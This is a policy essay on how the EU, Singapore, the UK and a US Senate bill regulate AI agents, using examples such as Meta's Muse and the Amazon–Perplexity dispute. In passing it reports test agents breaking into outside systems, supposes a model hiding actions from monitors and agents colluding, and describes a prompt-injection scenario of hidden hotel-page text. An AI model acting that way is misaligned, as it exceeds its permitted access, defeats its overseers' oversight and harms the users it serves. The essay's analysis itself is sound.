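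Most providers of high-risk systems also assess their own compliance, and providers themselves decide whether a system is high-risk. That classification can be difficult. In a March 2023 study by the AppliedAI Initiative, experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The figure may be lower now, because legislators hadn't finished the Act at the time. But Gardhouse and colleagues give newer examples that are just as hard to classify. A legal agent that analyses leases is ordinary office software, but it may become high-risk if somebody uses it in litigation, because it might then be evaluating evidence for a court.

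### Divided supervision and scarce experts

The split between the AI Office and national authorities matters most after something goes wrong. Suppose the furniture maker's agent rejects every applicant over 50. The model may have picked up a bias in training, the company may have written a careless instruction, or a background-check service may have returned faulty data. Providers must report serious incidents when they can establish a causal link to their system or model, but here the evidence is spread across three companies and possibly two regulators. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest collecting the information in the AI Office or another central body, which would be useful even if the division of powers stayed the same.

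An applicant who suspects discrimination can complain to a national authority, but the Act gives her no right to sue. To sue, she would have to rely on other law, such as the rules on discrimination or data protection. EU product liability law is also separate from the Act. Enforcement of the Act therefore depends mainly on public regulators, who need to understand agents.

There are few such people, and the AI Office struggles to hire them. In late 2025 it had 125 staff, against a target of 140, but several of its six units promote AI or deal with other subjects. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 when enforcement began. METR, the evaluator behind the time-horizon measure, has about 30 staff and concentrates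 on dangerous autonomous behaviour, whereas the EU unit must also cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

Pay is one reason for the shortage. Gardhouse and colleagues put base pay for senior technical jobs at the AI Office at $52,000 to $109,000. The UK's AI Security Institute pays $126,000 to $175,000, METR pays $200,000 to $340,000, and the European offices of leading AI companies typically pay $241,000 to $422,000, not counting shares. EU staff pay no national income tax on their salaries, so the gap in take-home pay is smaller, but it is still large. Slow recruitment and pressure to balance nationalities make hiring harder. The AI Office also has no clear source of the computing power needed for thorough tests, while the UK institute has priority access to national supercomputers.

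National authorities compete for the same experts. Germany's draft law provided for 100 posts at its authority, which would also run a regulatory sandbox and a help desk. A smaller country will find it harder to hire a team that can investigate an agent, and a company like the furniture maker may well be based in such a country.

### The Commission's reply

In ECO's *Bruxelas quer controlar riscos da IA sem perder terreno* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, concedes that modern agents didn't exist when the Commission launched the Act. But she argues that the EU already has a suitable legal framework, because providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce those models' risks, wherever the providers are based.

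The strongest form of this reply is that broad duties stay relevant longer than detailed ones. A 2021 law with specific rules for agents would have described products that no longer exist. The Act imposes a general duty to address systemic risk, and the Commission can update what it expects through the Code and guidelines without a new law. The Code already requires testing models with tools, and it lists loss of control as a risk. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves say it covers many of the dangers that agents pose.

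This is a good defence of the rules for frontier models, but a weaker one of the rules for high-risk systems, which depend heavily on a purpose that somebody wrote down before the agent started work. An agent built on a smaller model might also cause harm in a use the Act doesn't list as high-risk, and then most of the Act's demanding duties wouldn't apply to anyone. More staff would help the Commission enforce existing duties but wouldn't fill this gap.

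### Where enforcement stands

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a model provider that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million.

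The AI Office sent its first requests in late August. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and the other covered copyright and training data. Virkkunen said that about ten companies received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, but Mondaq reports more than 30 for copyright. She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work, which covers some of what the Code leaves to developers' discretion.

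OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily after their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this to Euronews and adds that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. The Commission could reply that Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, and that it would be strange if developers had to assess those risks but could ignore them during testing. The outcome could determine how much of an agent's most dangerous period the Act covers, since developers often test new capabilities long before they sell them.

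There is still little guidance specifically for agents. The European Commission's transparency guidelines, finished in July, cover agents that interact with people. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidance planned for 2026, including documents on responsibilities along the supply chain and on substantial modification, the two points the furniture maker most needs answered. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary" and has invited bids for technical help with evaluating their safety and security.

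The duties on high-risk systems don't apply yet, because the technical standards were late and legislators postponed them. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas, including employment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until December 2027, the furniture maker can let the agent screen applicants without anyone having to meet Article 14, although discrimination and data protection law already applies to every rejection.

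## Guidance and existing regulators in Singapore and the United Kingdom

Singapore and the United Kingdom have no general AI law like the EU's. Both countries apply their existing laws to AI agents and publish guidance on how companies should build and use them. This is quicker than legislating: Singapore published guidance specifically for agents in January 2026, while the EU's duties on high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027. But a company can ignore guidance without breaking the law, so this approach depends heavily on how well existing laws cover what agents do.

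### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. According to the ministry's press release, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Infocomm Media Development Authority developed it from a 2020 framework for AI in general. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four dimensions: companies should assess and limit risks before deploying an agent, make people meaningfully accountable for it, apply technical controls, and enable users to act responsibly.

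Suppose a wholesaler in Singapore wants an agent to pay its invoices. To limit the risk, it might keep the agent out of the payroll system. To make people accountable, it could name an employee to approve the first payment to any new supplier. According to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*, the framework asks for human accountability at critical points, so nobody has to approve every payment. The technical controls should cover the agent's whole life, so the wholesaler could test the agent on fake invoices before launch and log its payments afterwards. The bookkeepers who work with the agent also need training in what it is allowed to do so that they can catch its mistakes.

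Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, whether they built the agents or bought them. If the wholesaler skips the tests, it breaks no rule. But if the agent then causes a loss, the victim can sue under ordinary law, and the wholesaler can't escape liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own. A court might also use the framework to decide what a careful company would have done. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes it as a best-practice guide, which a claimant's lawyer would want to cite in court.

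The framework covers some of the same ground as the EU's rules on human oversight, but it applies to every organisation that deploys an agent in Singapore. A furniture maker there would get the same advice whether its agent booked trains or screened job applicants, whereas the one in Ghent had to work out whether a single request had moved its agent into a different legal category. Singapore can apply the framework this broadly because there is no penalty for ignoring it. The company also decides which points are critical, and may identify very few if it is in a hurry.

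In April 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) also chose guidance, publishing joint advice on adopting agentic AI. Such security advice deals with what an agent can access and who could hijack it. It is less relevant to whether a company treats the agent's users fairly, which has been the main concern of Britain's regulators.

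### A personal agent arrives in Britain

Meta launched Muse, its personal AI agent, in the UK on 24 November 2026. Muse can shop, book travel and send emails, and it works in WhatsApp or as a separate app. It had already been downloaded millions of times in the United States, according to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners*, and British companies including Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer and easyJet had agreed to make their apps and websites easier for it to use.

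Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) describes controls much like the ones Singapore recommends. Muse needs the user's approval for every purchase. For some other tasks, the user can give standing permission and choose how long it lasts. A user can let Muse read email without letting it send any. A separate "security agent" checks Muse's actions against these permissions, and Muse keeps a record of its actions and the user's approvals.

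The default settings are less cautious. Meta uses people's interactions with Muse to improve its AI unless they opt out, although it removes details such as names and phone numbers and doesn't share the conversations with its advertising systems. Facebook, Instagram and Threads connect automatically if the user keeps them in the same Accounts Centre.

In the week before the launch, Reuters reported that some Meta employees were worried about how Muse performed. One received a reminder to answer a relative's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. In another case, Muse delivered a message containing random bank balances. Most of the reported problems seem to have come from a bug that Meta has since fixed. An approval step for purchases would not have prevented either incident, because Muse wasn't buying anything. The problem was what Muse read and passed on, which is a matter for data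 protection law.

### Four regulators and one product

Four regulators share responsibility for a product like Muse. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer and competition law, the ICO enforces data protection law, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial services, and Ofcom regulates communications and online safety. They coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF).

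On 30 October the DRCF regulators published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal agents. They wrote that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it", a passage quoted in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026). They also asked businesses to consider how customers will give an agent permission to act, learn about commercial interests behind its recommendations, and put things right after a mistake.

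On 16 November, eight days before Muse arrived, the DRCF (2026) sent the Chancellor and three other ministers a joint letter setting out what the regulators expect of companies. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) summarises these expectations as talking to the regulators early, working out which legal requirements apply, meeting them before launch, and checking later changes to the product against the same requirements. According to a sentence of the letter quoted in Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score* (2026), some companies had engaged "early and constructively", but others had been late or less open with some of the regulators.

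The complaint is about companies but is addressed to ministers, probably because Britain has no general approval process for agents. A company needs permission in advance if its agent provides a regulated financial service, but otherwise it can usually launch the agent first and deal with regulators afterwards.

The CMA got the most concrete result. Its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said that Meta had made its terms and conditions fairer after several weeks of talks, according to LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*. She didn't say in those comments which terms had changed, so it is hard to judge how much users gained. She added that the CMA now had to examine how Muse works in practice.

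Meta had good reason to listen. In March the CMA had told businesses to disclose their use of agents where this might affect a customer's decision, design agents with consumer rights in mind, have people review the agents' performance, and fix problems quickly. A company that breaks consumer law through an agent faces a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover (Reed Smith, 2026). For Meta, the maximum would be many billions of pounds.

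According to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), Meta has committed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme so that the ICO can scrutinise the technology, the user experience and feedback as Muse develops. The statement contains no timetable and no commitment to publish the reports. If Meta withdrew from the scheme, the ICO could still investigate under data protection law, but it would probably learn about problems later.

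Some legal questions about Muse are still unsettled. *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (2026), by ICO executive director William Malcolm, gives two examples. An agent's access to data can change from task to task, which may create security risks. People may also authorise an action without understanding its risks. The ICO stopped collecting evidence on these questions on 20 November and plans to publish guidance in spring 2027, several months after Muse's first British users connected their email.

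### When an update changes the law that applies

Muse will change after launch, and small changes can make different laws apply. Suppose a personal agent starts as a budgeting tool that helps a user understand her household's spending. An update then lets it recommend a credit card, and a later one lets it fill in the application. The agent may now be doing credit broking, which requires FCA authorisation, although the user still sees the same app.

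According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the FCA looks at what an agent does, so a company can't avoid the need for authorisation by calling itself a technology provider. Payment services and financial advice may need authorisation, and the FCA can intervene if someone offers a regulated service without it. Customers will also start sending agents to their banks. The FCA wants banks and other financial firms to plan how they will recognise an agent and establish what its user has allowed, and to consider whether to accept payments that an agent has ordered.

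This approach handles new abilities better than the EU's high-risk list does, at least in finance, because nobody has to decide in advance what the agent is for. The rules apply once it starts to arrange credit, whatever its makers intended. But the FCA may have trouble noticing when that happens, since a company can release an update overnight and the regulator may hear about it from a customer.

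Access to an inbox raises a similar problem in data protection law, because an inbox contains messages from people who have never used Muse or agreed to its use of their data. Legal 500 advises companies to consider, before enabling this access, what data the agent needs, their lawful basis for using it, and how they will inform the other people. Informing them is difficult because someone who writes to a user is unlikely to read Meta's privacy notice first.

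Retailers can set some limits by contract. A shop may be willing to let an agent check an order's status but want to assess separately whether it may start a return or request a refund. Legal 500 suggests that the contract should list the permitted actions and require notice, testing or approval before the supplier adds another. Mondaq's *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI* reports that some large companies have banned their suppliers from using agents at all. It objects that a blanket ban also covers harmless tools, such as an agent that manages a supplier's own stock. A small shop dealing with Meta is unlikely to have much say over either kind of clause.

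### The ICO's enquiries and its admission

In October, the ICO said it had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute about recent testing and deployment of agents. Some agents had reportedly got around protections and entered outside systems, including Hugging Face's. The ICO wanted to know what risk assessments and safeguards had been in place at the time.

The dispute in Brussels over tests before a product goes on sale matters less to the ICO, because data protection law applies to the use of personal data whether or not anything is on sale. But if an escaped agent had damaged a system without touching anyone's personal data, the ICO would have had little to investigate.

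The same announcement covered two years of work on the large models that agents run on. Ten developers, including Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, had changed their practices or promised to, for example by giving people clearer information and better ways to exercise their rights. An eleventh, xAI, dropped out of the programme when the ICO opened a formal investigation into its Grok system.

But the ICO acknowledged that current ways of training these models present "technical challenges" for complying with UK data protection law, and said it was raising the matter with the government. Deletion is probably one of these challenges. A company can remove a person's address from a database, but it can't easily find and remove what a model has learned from that address.

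This admission is significant because the ICO enforces the law. If common training practices are hard to reconcile with the law, the ICO can punish companies for them, tolerate them or ask for the law to change. Guidance can clarify a doubtful case but can't make an unlawful practice lawful. People who favour relying on existing law assume that it basically fits, but the ICO has doubts about that.

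### What guidance can change and what it can't compel

Guidance is most useful to companies that want to comply but don't know how. A sole trader, for example, is more likely to read a page of plain advice than to hire a lawyer. Firms in an innovation programme on agents told the DRCF that privacy requirements could take a long time to work through, and that small companies, startups and sole traders particularly needed clarity.

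Guidance can also influence reluctant companies if there is a law behind it. The CMA's talks with Meta took a few weeks, and a formal case would have taken much longer. A company in such talks will find it harder to plead ignorance later, because the regulator has already described what it considers a breach. Some documents have less force. In a March paper on the future of agents, the DRCF warned about collusion and hidden messages between agents, but the regulators stated that the paper did not indicate their current or future policy.

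Guidance with no law behind it depends on goodwill. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to assess their risks, but British regulators have no equivalent rule to enforce. If the model behind a shopping agent hid its actions from monitoring software, they could act only if a consumer had been misled, data mishandled or a financial service provided without authorisation. The AI Security Institute studies such behaviour, but it isn't a regulator and can't order a developer to withhold a model.

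Another gap concerns agents that use public services for citizens. Tom Loosemore, who writes about digital change, complained the day after the joint letter that he knew of no senior figure in government who had published a position on them. The four regulators mostly protect consumers, but an agent's mistake can do more harm in public services than in shopping. If an agent misstates a person's income on a benefits claim, she may lose the money she lives on or be accused of fraud. Loosemore fears that if the government waits, technology companies will set the rules in practice. Because the government runs these services, it could begin to fill the gap now by publishing terms for agents, without a new statute.

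Customers might discipline companies where regulators can't, but only for mistakes they notice. They will notice if an agent orders the wrong shoes, but probably not if it steers them towards a shop that pays commission. In surveys reported by Lewis Silkin, 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% to place an order, and 60% said they would abandon a shopping agent after one mistake. Survey answers are an imperfect guide to behaviour, as Muse's downloads suggest.

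### Whether to wait for evidence

In *Preparing for AI Agent Governance*, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, argues that policymakers should gather evidence before they write prescriptive rules, because nobody yet knows enough about how people will use agents or what effects the agents will have. It recommends sandboxes and testbeds, in which companies try out new systems under a regulator's supervision, and sets out 12 main research questions and 45 narrower ones.

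A sandbox could help with the ICO's doubt about permissions, for instance. Regulators might ask 200 volunteers to use an agent that requests permission for each task and another 200 to use one with standing permissions. A week later, they could ask both groups what their agents were allowed to do and compare the answers with the settings. If most people with standing permissions had forgotten about them, regulators would have evidence for a rule that makes permissions expire. Without that evidence, they might require so many requests that users stopped reading them.

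The EU has had trouble fitting general-purpose agents into its older categories, which supports this argument. Britain already has some of what the alternative requires. The Financial Conduct Authority's AI Lab helps firms test agents, and the regulator plans a "policy sprint" on the subject.

However, the Partnership on AI was describing 2025 when it said that unreliable agents had held back adoption and given policymakers time to prepare, and much of that time has now passed. Millions of people are downloading Muse, so the largest trial of personal agents is taking place outside any sandbox, with participants who didn't sign up as test subjects. Sandboxes also attract companies that are comfortable with supervision, so regulators may learn the least about the riskiest companies.

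Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, took the opposite view in September 2026 and called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Hansard's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026) records an earlier Lords debate in which the Conservative peer Lord Holmes said there was a case for a cross-sector AI bill.

Ministers had taken a different route in January, when they wrote to 19 existing regulators, from the schools inspectorate to the water regulator. DSIT and DBT's *How will regulators enable safe AI powered innovation* (2026) is the template for those letters. The finance industry is content with this approach. A plan that two bank executives developed for the government concluded that the current principles-based rules work well and should stay, and the trade body techUK reports in its *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* that its members agree. They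 find the rules hard to navigate, but would rather have a support hub than a new law. Their view is reasonable for finance, where regulators already have strong powers and companies need permission to operate, but it is little evidence that the approach would work for benefits offices or police forces, which a human rights committee would examine first.

A single regulator would simplify some things. If Muse misread an email from a user's friend and arranged the wrong insurance, the user might have grounds to complain to the ICO, the CMA and the FCA. One body could take the complaint and investigate the whole failure. It could also pool technical staff, who are scarce, as the EU's AI Office has found. But the new body would still need people who understand insurance law, and the FCA already employs them. The EU also still divides supervision between the AI Office and national authorities.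 Giving the existing regulators a shared technical team and a common complaints desk would bring many of the same benefits with less upheaval.

The case for a bill is stronger where no regulator has the necessary power. Parliament could require every company that offers a personal agent in the UK to notify the regulators before launch and to report faults and major updates afterwards, much as Meta has agreed to report to the ICO. The bill could be short, because it wouldn't have to define a friendly agent or list high-risk uses. Regulators would get evidence from companies that would never volunteer for a sandbox, and could ask for stricter duties where the reports showed a need. The conflict between model training and data protection law would remain, and more evidence may not settle it, because Parliament has to decide how much privacy it is willing to give up for these models.

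## The US bill that would make consumer agents loyal to their users

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner has proposed the AI AGENT Act, which would let people send an agent of their choice to large online platforms and require the agent to be loyal to its user. The bill would therefore settle whose interests an agent has to serve, which a duty to notify regulators, like the one Parliament could impose on personal agents, does not. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, calls the bill the first draft federal law to deal with the power of AI agents.

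Warner published a draft for comment on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists him as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, where the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as pending. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before a new Congress meets in January 2027. Warner said in September that only "a set of safety protocols" could pass in the short term, according to The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*. The bill is therefore more likely to influence later legislation than to become law soon. The wording discussed below comes from the June draft, and Davis Wright Tremaine finds the same main parts in the bill as introduced.

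### A right to send an agent

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a draft bill from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), covers "custodial user agents". These agents deal openly with a large platform on a user's behalf, within documented limits and under an express authorisation that she can revoke. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Such a platform may sell goods, run a social network, or offer financial or AI services.

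Suppose a traveller has an account with a hotel-booking site of that size and tells her agent to "book a good hotel in New York", to use Davis Wright Tremaine's example. The site would have to give the agent access on the same terms as the traveller, through an interface open to all registered agents. If the site has its own booking assistant, it would have to give outside agents a functionally equivalent interface. It could charge for heavy use, but only in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access.

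The site may also refuse an agent that fails its privacy or security standards. It must then tell the agent's provider why, allow 14 days to fix the problem, and report the refusal to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. The provider can appeal to the FTC.

Goodman compares this with a 1968 ruling that made American telephone companies let customers attach other firms' equipment to the network. Warner tried something similar for social media in 2019, without success. The European Union already requires its largest platforms to open up to competitors' services, but Goodman notes that it has struggled to enforce this against Meta and Apple.

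### Amazon's attempt to keep an agent out

Under current US law, a platform has no general duty to admit agents, and Amazon has spent more than a year in court trying to exclude one. The AI company Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise the company's AI products to use its shop. Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

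Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The shoppers had given the Assistant permission to use their accounts, but Amazon hadn't. As Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* reports, Amazon argued that the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers directed them. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser feature that fills in a user's address.

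On 9 March 2026, federal judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before a case is fully decided. She barred Perplexity from using agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and ordered it to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order on 16 March, a day before it was due to take effect (Digital Commerce 360, 2026).

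The appeals court overturned the injunction on 4 August. The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges took "whoever" to mean a person. They held that the Assistant is a tool and the user was the person who accessed Amazon. They also worried that a broader reading could expose people to criminal charges for shopping with an AI browser.

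That is a sensible way to read a criminal statute, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on the route the data takes. Perplexity's servers chose the steps, and if they had sent the same requests to Amazon directly, the court might have decided differently. The court expressly declined to set general rules for agents. Amazon can also still enforce its terms of service as a contract. In an earlier case, hiQ Labs won a ruling under the anti-hacking law over its copying of public LinkedIn profiles. A lower court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment for $500,000.

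Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, but the court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026) reported on 1 December that Judge Chesney's court had trimmed Amazon's amended complaint but let claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead.

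The appeals court took one legal tool away from Amazon, but Warner's bill would go further and give shoppers a right to use an agent on Amazon's site. In return, Perplexity would have to register, and the Assistant would have to identify itself and meet Amazon's published security standards. However, Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't deal with an agent that controls the user's browser and looks to the platform like the user. The bill assumes that agents will use a separate access channel. An agent that hides what it is may not meet the definition of a custodial user agent, which has to act transparently, so the duties of loyalty might not apply to it. If the August ruling stands, a company could avoid those duties by continuing to run its agent through the user's browser.

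### What the agent owes the traveller

A registered agent may not benefit itself at the traveller's expense, cause her reasonably foreseeable harm, or go against her directions or reasonable expectations. It must show the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person. It must protect her data and record its actions in real time, and she can ask to see those records. It needs her specific permission before it passes any of its authority to another company's agent, for example to handle the payment.

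Warner's office describes this as behaving in a "fiduciary-like manner" in a summary titled *AI AGENT Act*. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, has a legal duty to put someone else's interests first. The scholars Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain earlier proposed similar duties for online platforms, but Congress never adopted them.

The duties of loyalty can be hard to apply to a hotel booking. Suppose two hotels suit the traveller equally well at $250 a night, and one of them pays the agent's provider a $20 commission. Choosing that hotel costs her nothing, so the draft may allow it. Now suppose the hotel that pays commission charges $280 and has slightly better reviews, and the agent books it. The agent may have chosen it for the commission, or made a fair guess at what she meant by "good". Goodman warns that an honest mistake about a user's wishes may be hard to tell from favouritism.

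A single booking can't show whether an agent favours hotels that pay it a commission, but a repeated test might. An examiner could make the same request a thousand times, switching which of two hotels pays the commission, and see whether the agent's choice changes with it. This would detect favouritism without requiring anyone to define a good hotel, though it wouldn't detect a loyal agent that is bad at guessing what its user wants.

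Guessing well is hard because people weigh price against comfort, status and ethics, and may not be able to explain how. Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, has studied how the law on people who act for others might apply to AI agents. Goodman reports his view that the duty of loyalty is far from straightforward for these agents and needs support from both regulation and their design. One modest design feature would have the agent ask about her budget before it books. The draft doesn't require this, although a prudent human assistant would probably do it.

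The traveller can't waive any of these duties, whether by contract or by consent, so a term allowing the agent to prefer "partner hotels" would not excuse a disloyal choice. The agent may use her data only as reasonably necessary for the service, and never for advertising, profiling or sale. Meta's default of using people's interactions with Muse to improve its AI would be hard to defend under the draft, and asking for consent first probably wouldn't help.

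Davis Wright Tremaine expects such duties to push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees. Users who would rather trade their data for a free agent couldn't, and those who can't afford a subscription may be left with unregistered agents.

### Who pays for the wrong room

Suppose the traveller expected to pay about $250 a night, and the agent books three nights at $700 a night without asking. The room is non-refundable, so the mistake has cost her $1,350. The agent has probably breached its duties, because she could reasonably expect it to ask before spending that much. She can complain to the FTC, which can fine the provider and count each affected user as a separate violation.

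None of this gets her money back. The draft doesn't create a right to sue the provider or set out how to divide losses among the user, the agent's provider, the platform and the seller. It also doesn't settle when an agent's booking legally binds its user. The provider must take "reasonable measures" to make its agents comply. For enforcement, the draft treats the agents' violations as the provider's own when there is a pattern or practice of them, and one expensive room is unlikely to be a pattern.

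Existing law only partly helps the traveller. Rules on unauthorised payments protect someone whose card has been stolen, but she gave the agent her card. The hotel can say it accepted an ordinary booking in good faith. The bill could even strengthen the hotel's position, because a verified credential showing that she had authorised the agent makes it more reasonable for the hotel to believe she wanted the room.

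The result should arguably be different if the hotel misled the agent. Language models sometimes mistake text they read while working for a user's instructions, and attackers exploit this through "prompt injection". For example, the hotel could put text on its page, hidden from human visitors, telling AI agents that their users have already approved the most expensive suite. It could then hardly claim to have accepted the booking in good faith, so the United Nations' model law on automated contracting would count against it too.

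Many cases will be less clear. "Best value in Manhattan" is ordinary advertising, even when an agent reads it. A page written to rank highly with agents is perhaps no worse than one written to rank highly in a search engine. Davis Wright Tremaine expects regulators to have trouble separating persuasion from interference. The draft puts duties on agents and platforms, but not on sellers who write for agents. It lets a platform exclude an agent that repeatedly facilitates fraud, which helps when the agent is dishonest but does little about a dishonest hotel.

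A legislature could fill this gap without resolving every case. For example, it could require providers to refund bookings that clearly exceed what the user authorised, and let them recover the money from a seller that planted misleading text. Unlike the traveller, the provider can improve the agent and spread the cost over all its customers. The rule would need a limit, or some users would give vague instructions and claim a refund whenever they disliked a booking.

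### Registration before inspection

A provider must register with the FTC before its agents use the new interfaces. The FTC may let providers register by declaring that they comply, and then has 180 days to evaluate the registration. An agent could therefore apparently operate for almost six months before anyone examines it. If the agent breaches its duties, the FTC can remove its provider from the register, and platforms may block the agent.

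The FTC may also recognise independent bodies to certify agents. Certification creates a "rebuttable presumption" of compliance, so the FTC would assume that a certified agent meets its duties unless evidence showed otherwise. This benefit is smaller than the protection from strict liability that Scherer proposed, but it raises the same question of what a certifier can test. It should at least be feasible for certifiers to run the commission test described above.

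The rule on certifiers' independence is also fairly weak. A certifier cannot earn most of its revenue from any single agent provider or large platform, but it could earn a third from each of three providers and still qualify. It would then have good reason not to fail any of them.

The FTC's independence is also in doubt. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. Goodman thinks parts of the bill, especially registration, assume a less political FTC than the present one. A company that depends on being registered might be reluctant to offend a president who can replace the FTC's leaders.

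### Identifying an agent and tracing its actions

The booking site needs a way to confirm that the traveller sent the agent. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, would have to identify suitable open protocols or publish model standards. These would cover credentials that limit an agent's authority, checks on its identity and registration, immediate revocation, and auditable records. The draft's timetable is awkward because platforms would have to publish documentation for their interfaces after 120 days, two months before NIST's deadline.

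With such a credential, the agent could show the site which company provides it and that it has authority until Friday to book a hotel for this customer. If she changed her mind on Wednesday, the site would learn that the agent's authority had ended. If the agent had already made a bad booking, its records might show which pages it had read and when it paid.

The records are less useful to anyone except the traveller, because the draft lets her have them deleted as well as see them. If she had used the agent to defraud the hotel, she could have the evidence deleted unless another law required the provider to keep it. Goodman adds that reliable explanations of why an agent acted as it did aren't available yet, and that when several agents have interacted, people often can't trace a bad outcome to one of them. She doesn't consider these problems fatal, because legal requirements can push companies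 to develop better auditing if the government has the capacity to insist on it.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have introduced a House bill about agents inside organisations' own networks. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reports that their Stop Rogue AI Act would give NIST a year to publish standards for deploying agents securely. Organisations would keep a continuous, machine-readable inventory of their agents and tamper-proof logs of what the agents do. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. A booking site could use such an inventory to find a forgotten agent on its own servers, but would learn little from it about the agents that visitors send.

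Before either bill, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues, suggested identifying each running instance of an AI system, much as one can identify a particular Boeing 747 as well as its type. People dealing with the instance could look up its safety certificates or find out whom to contact if it malfunctioned. Warner's register is less precise because it lists providers. If one provider runs a million copies of an agent, the hotel can use the register to find the company but not the copy that made the booking. But precise identifiers reduce privacy, since hotels could use a permanent one to follow the traveller from site to site.

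Other proposals, associated with the legal scholar Kevin Werbach and others, would arrange registration in tiers. An agent that only compares prices might need a short form, while one that can move a person's savings might need certification first. Warner's draft leaves room for this by letting the FTC set special terms where privacy, money or personal safety is at stake. Tiers would also help hobbyists, because the draft counts someone who runs an agent purely for herself as a provider. She would have to register with a federal agency before her agent could use a platform's interface to book her a room.

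| Question after a bad booking | Where an answer might be |
|---|---|
| Which company provides the agent? | The register |
| Had the traveller authorised it to book hotels? | The credential |
| Had she authorised this price? | The credential, if it includes a spending limit |
| What did the agent read and do? | The agent's records, unless she has had them deleted |
| Why did it choose this hotel? | Possibly nowhere |
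| Has the provider changed the model since registration? | The provider's own files |
| Did an unregistered agent make the booking through her browser? | The platform's own detection software, if it works |

### Loyal agents and everybody else

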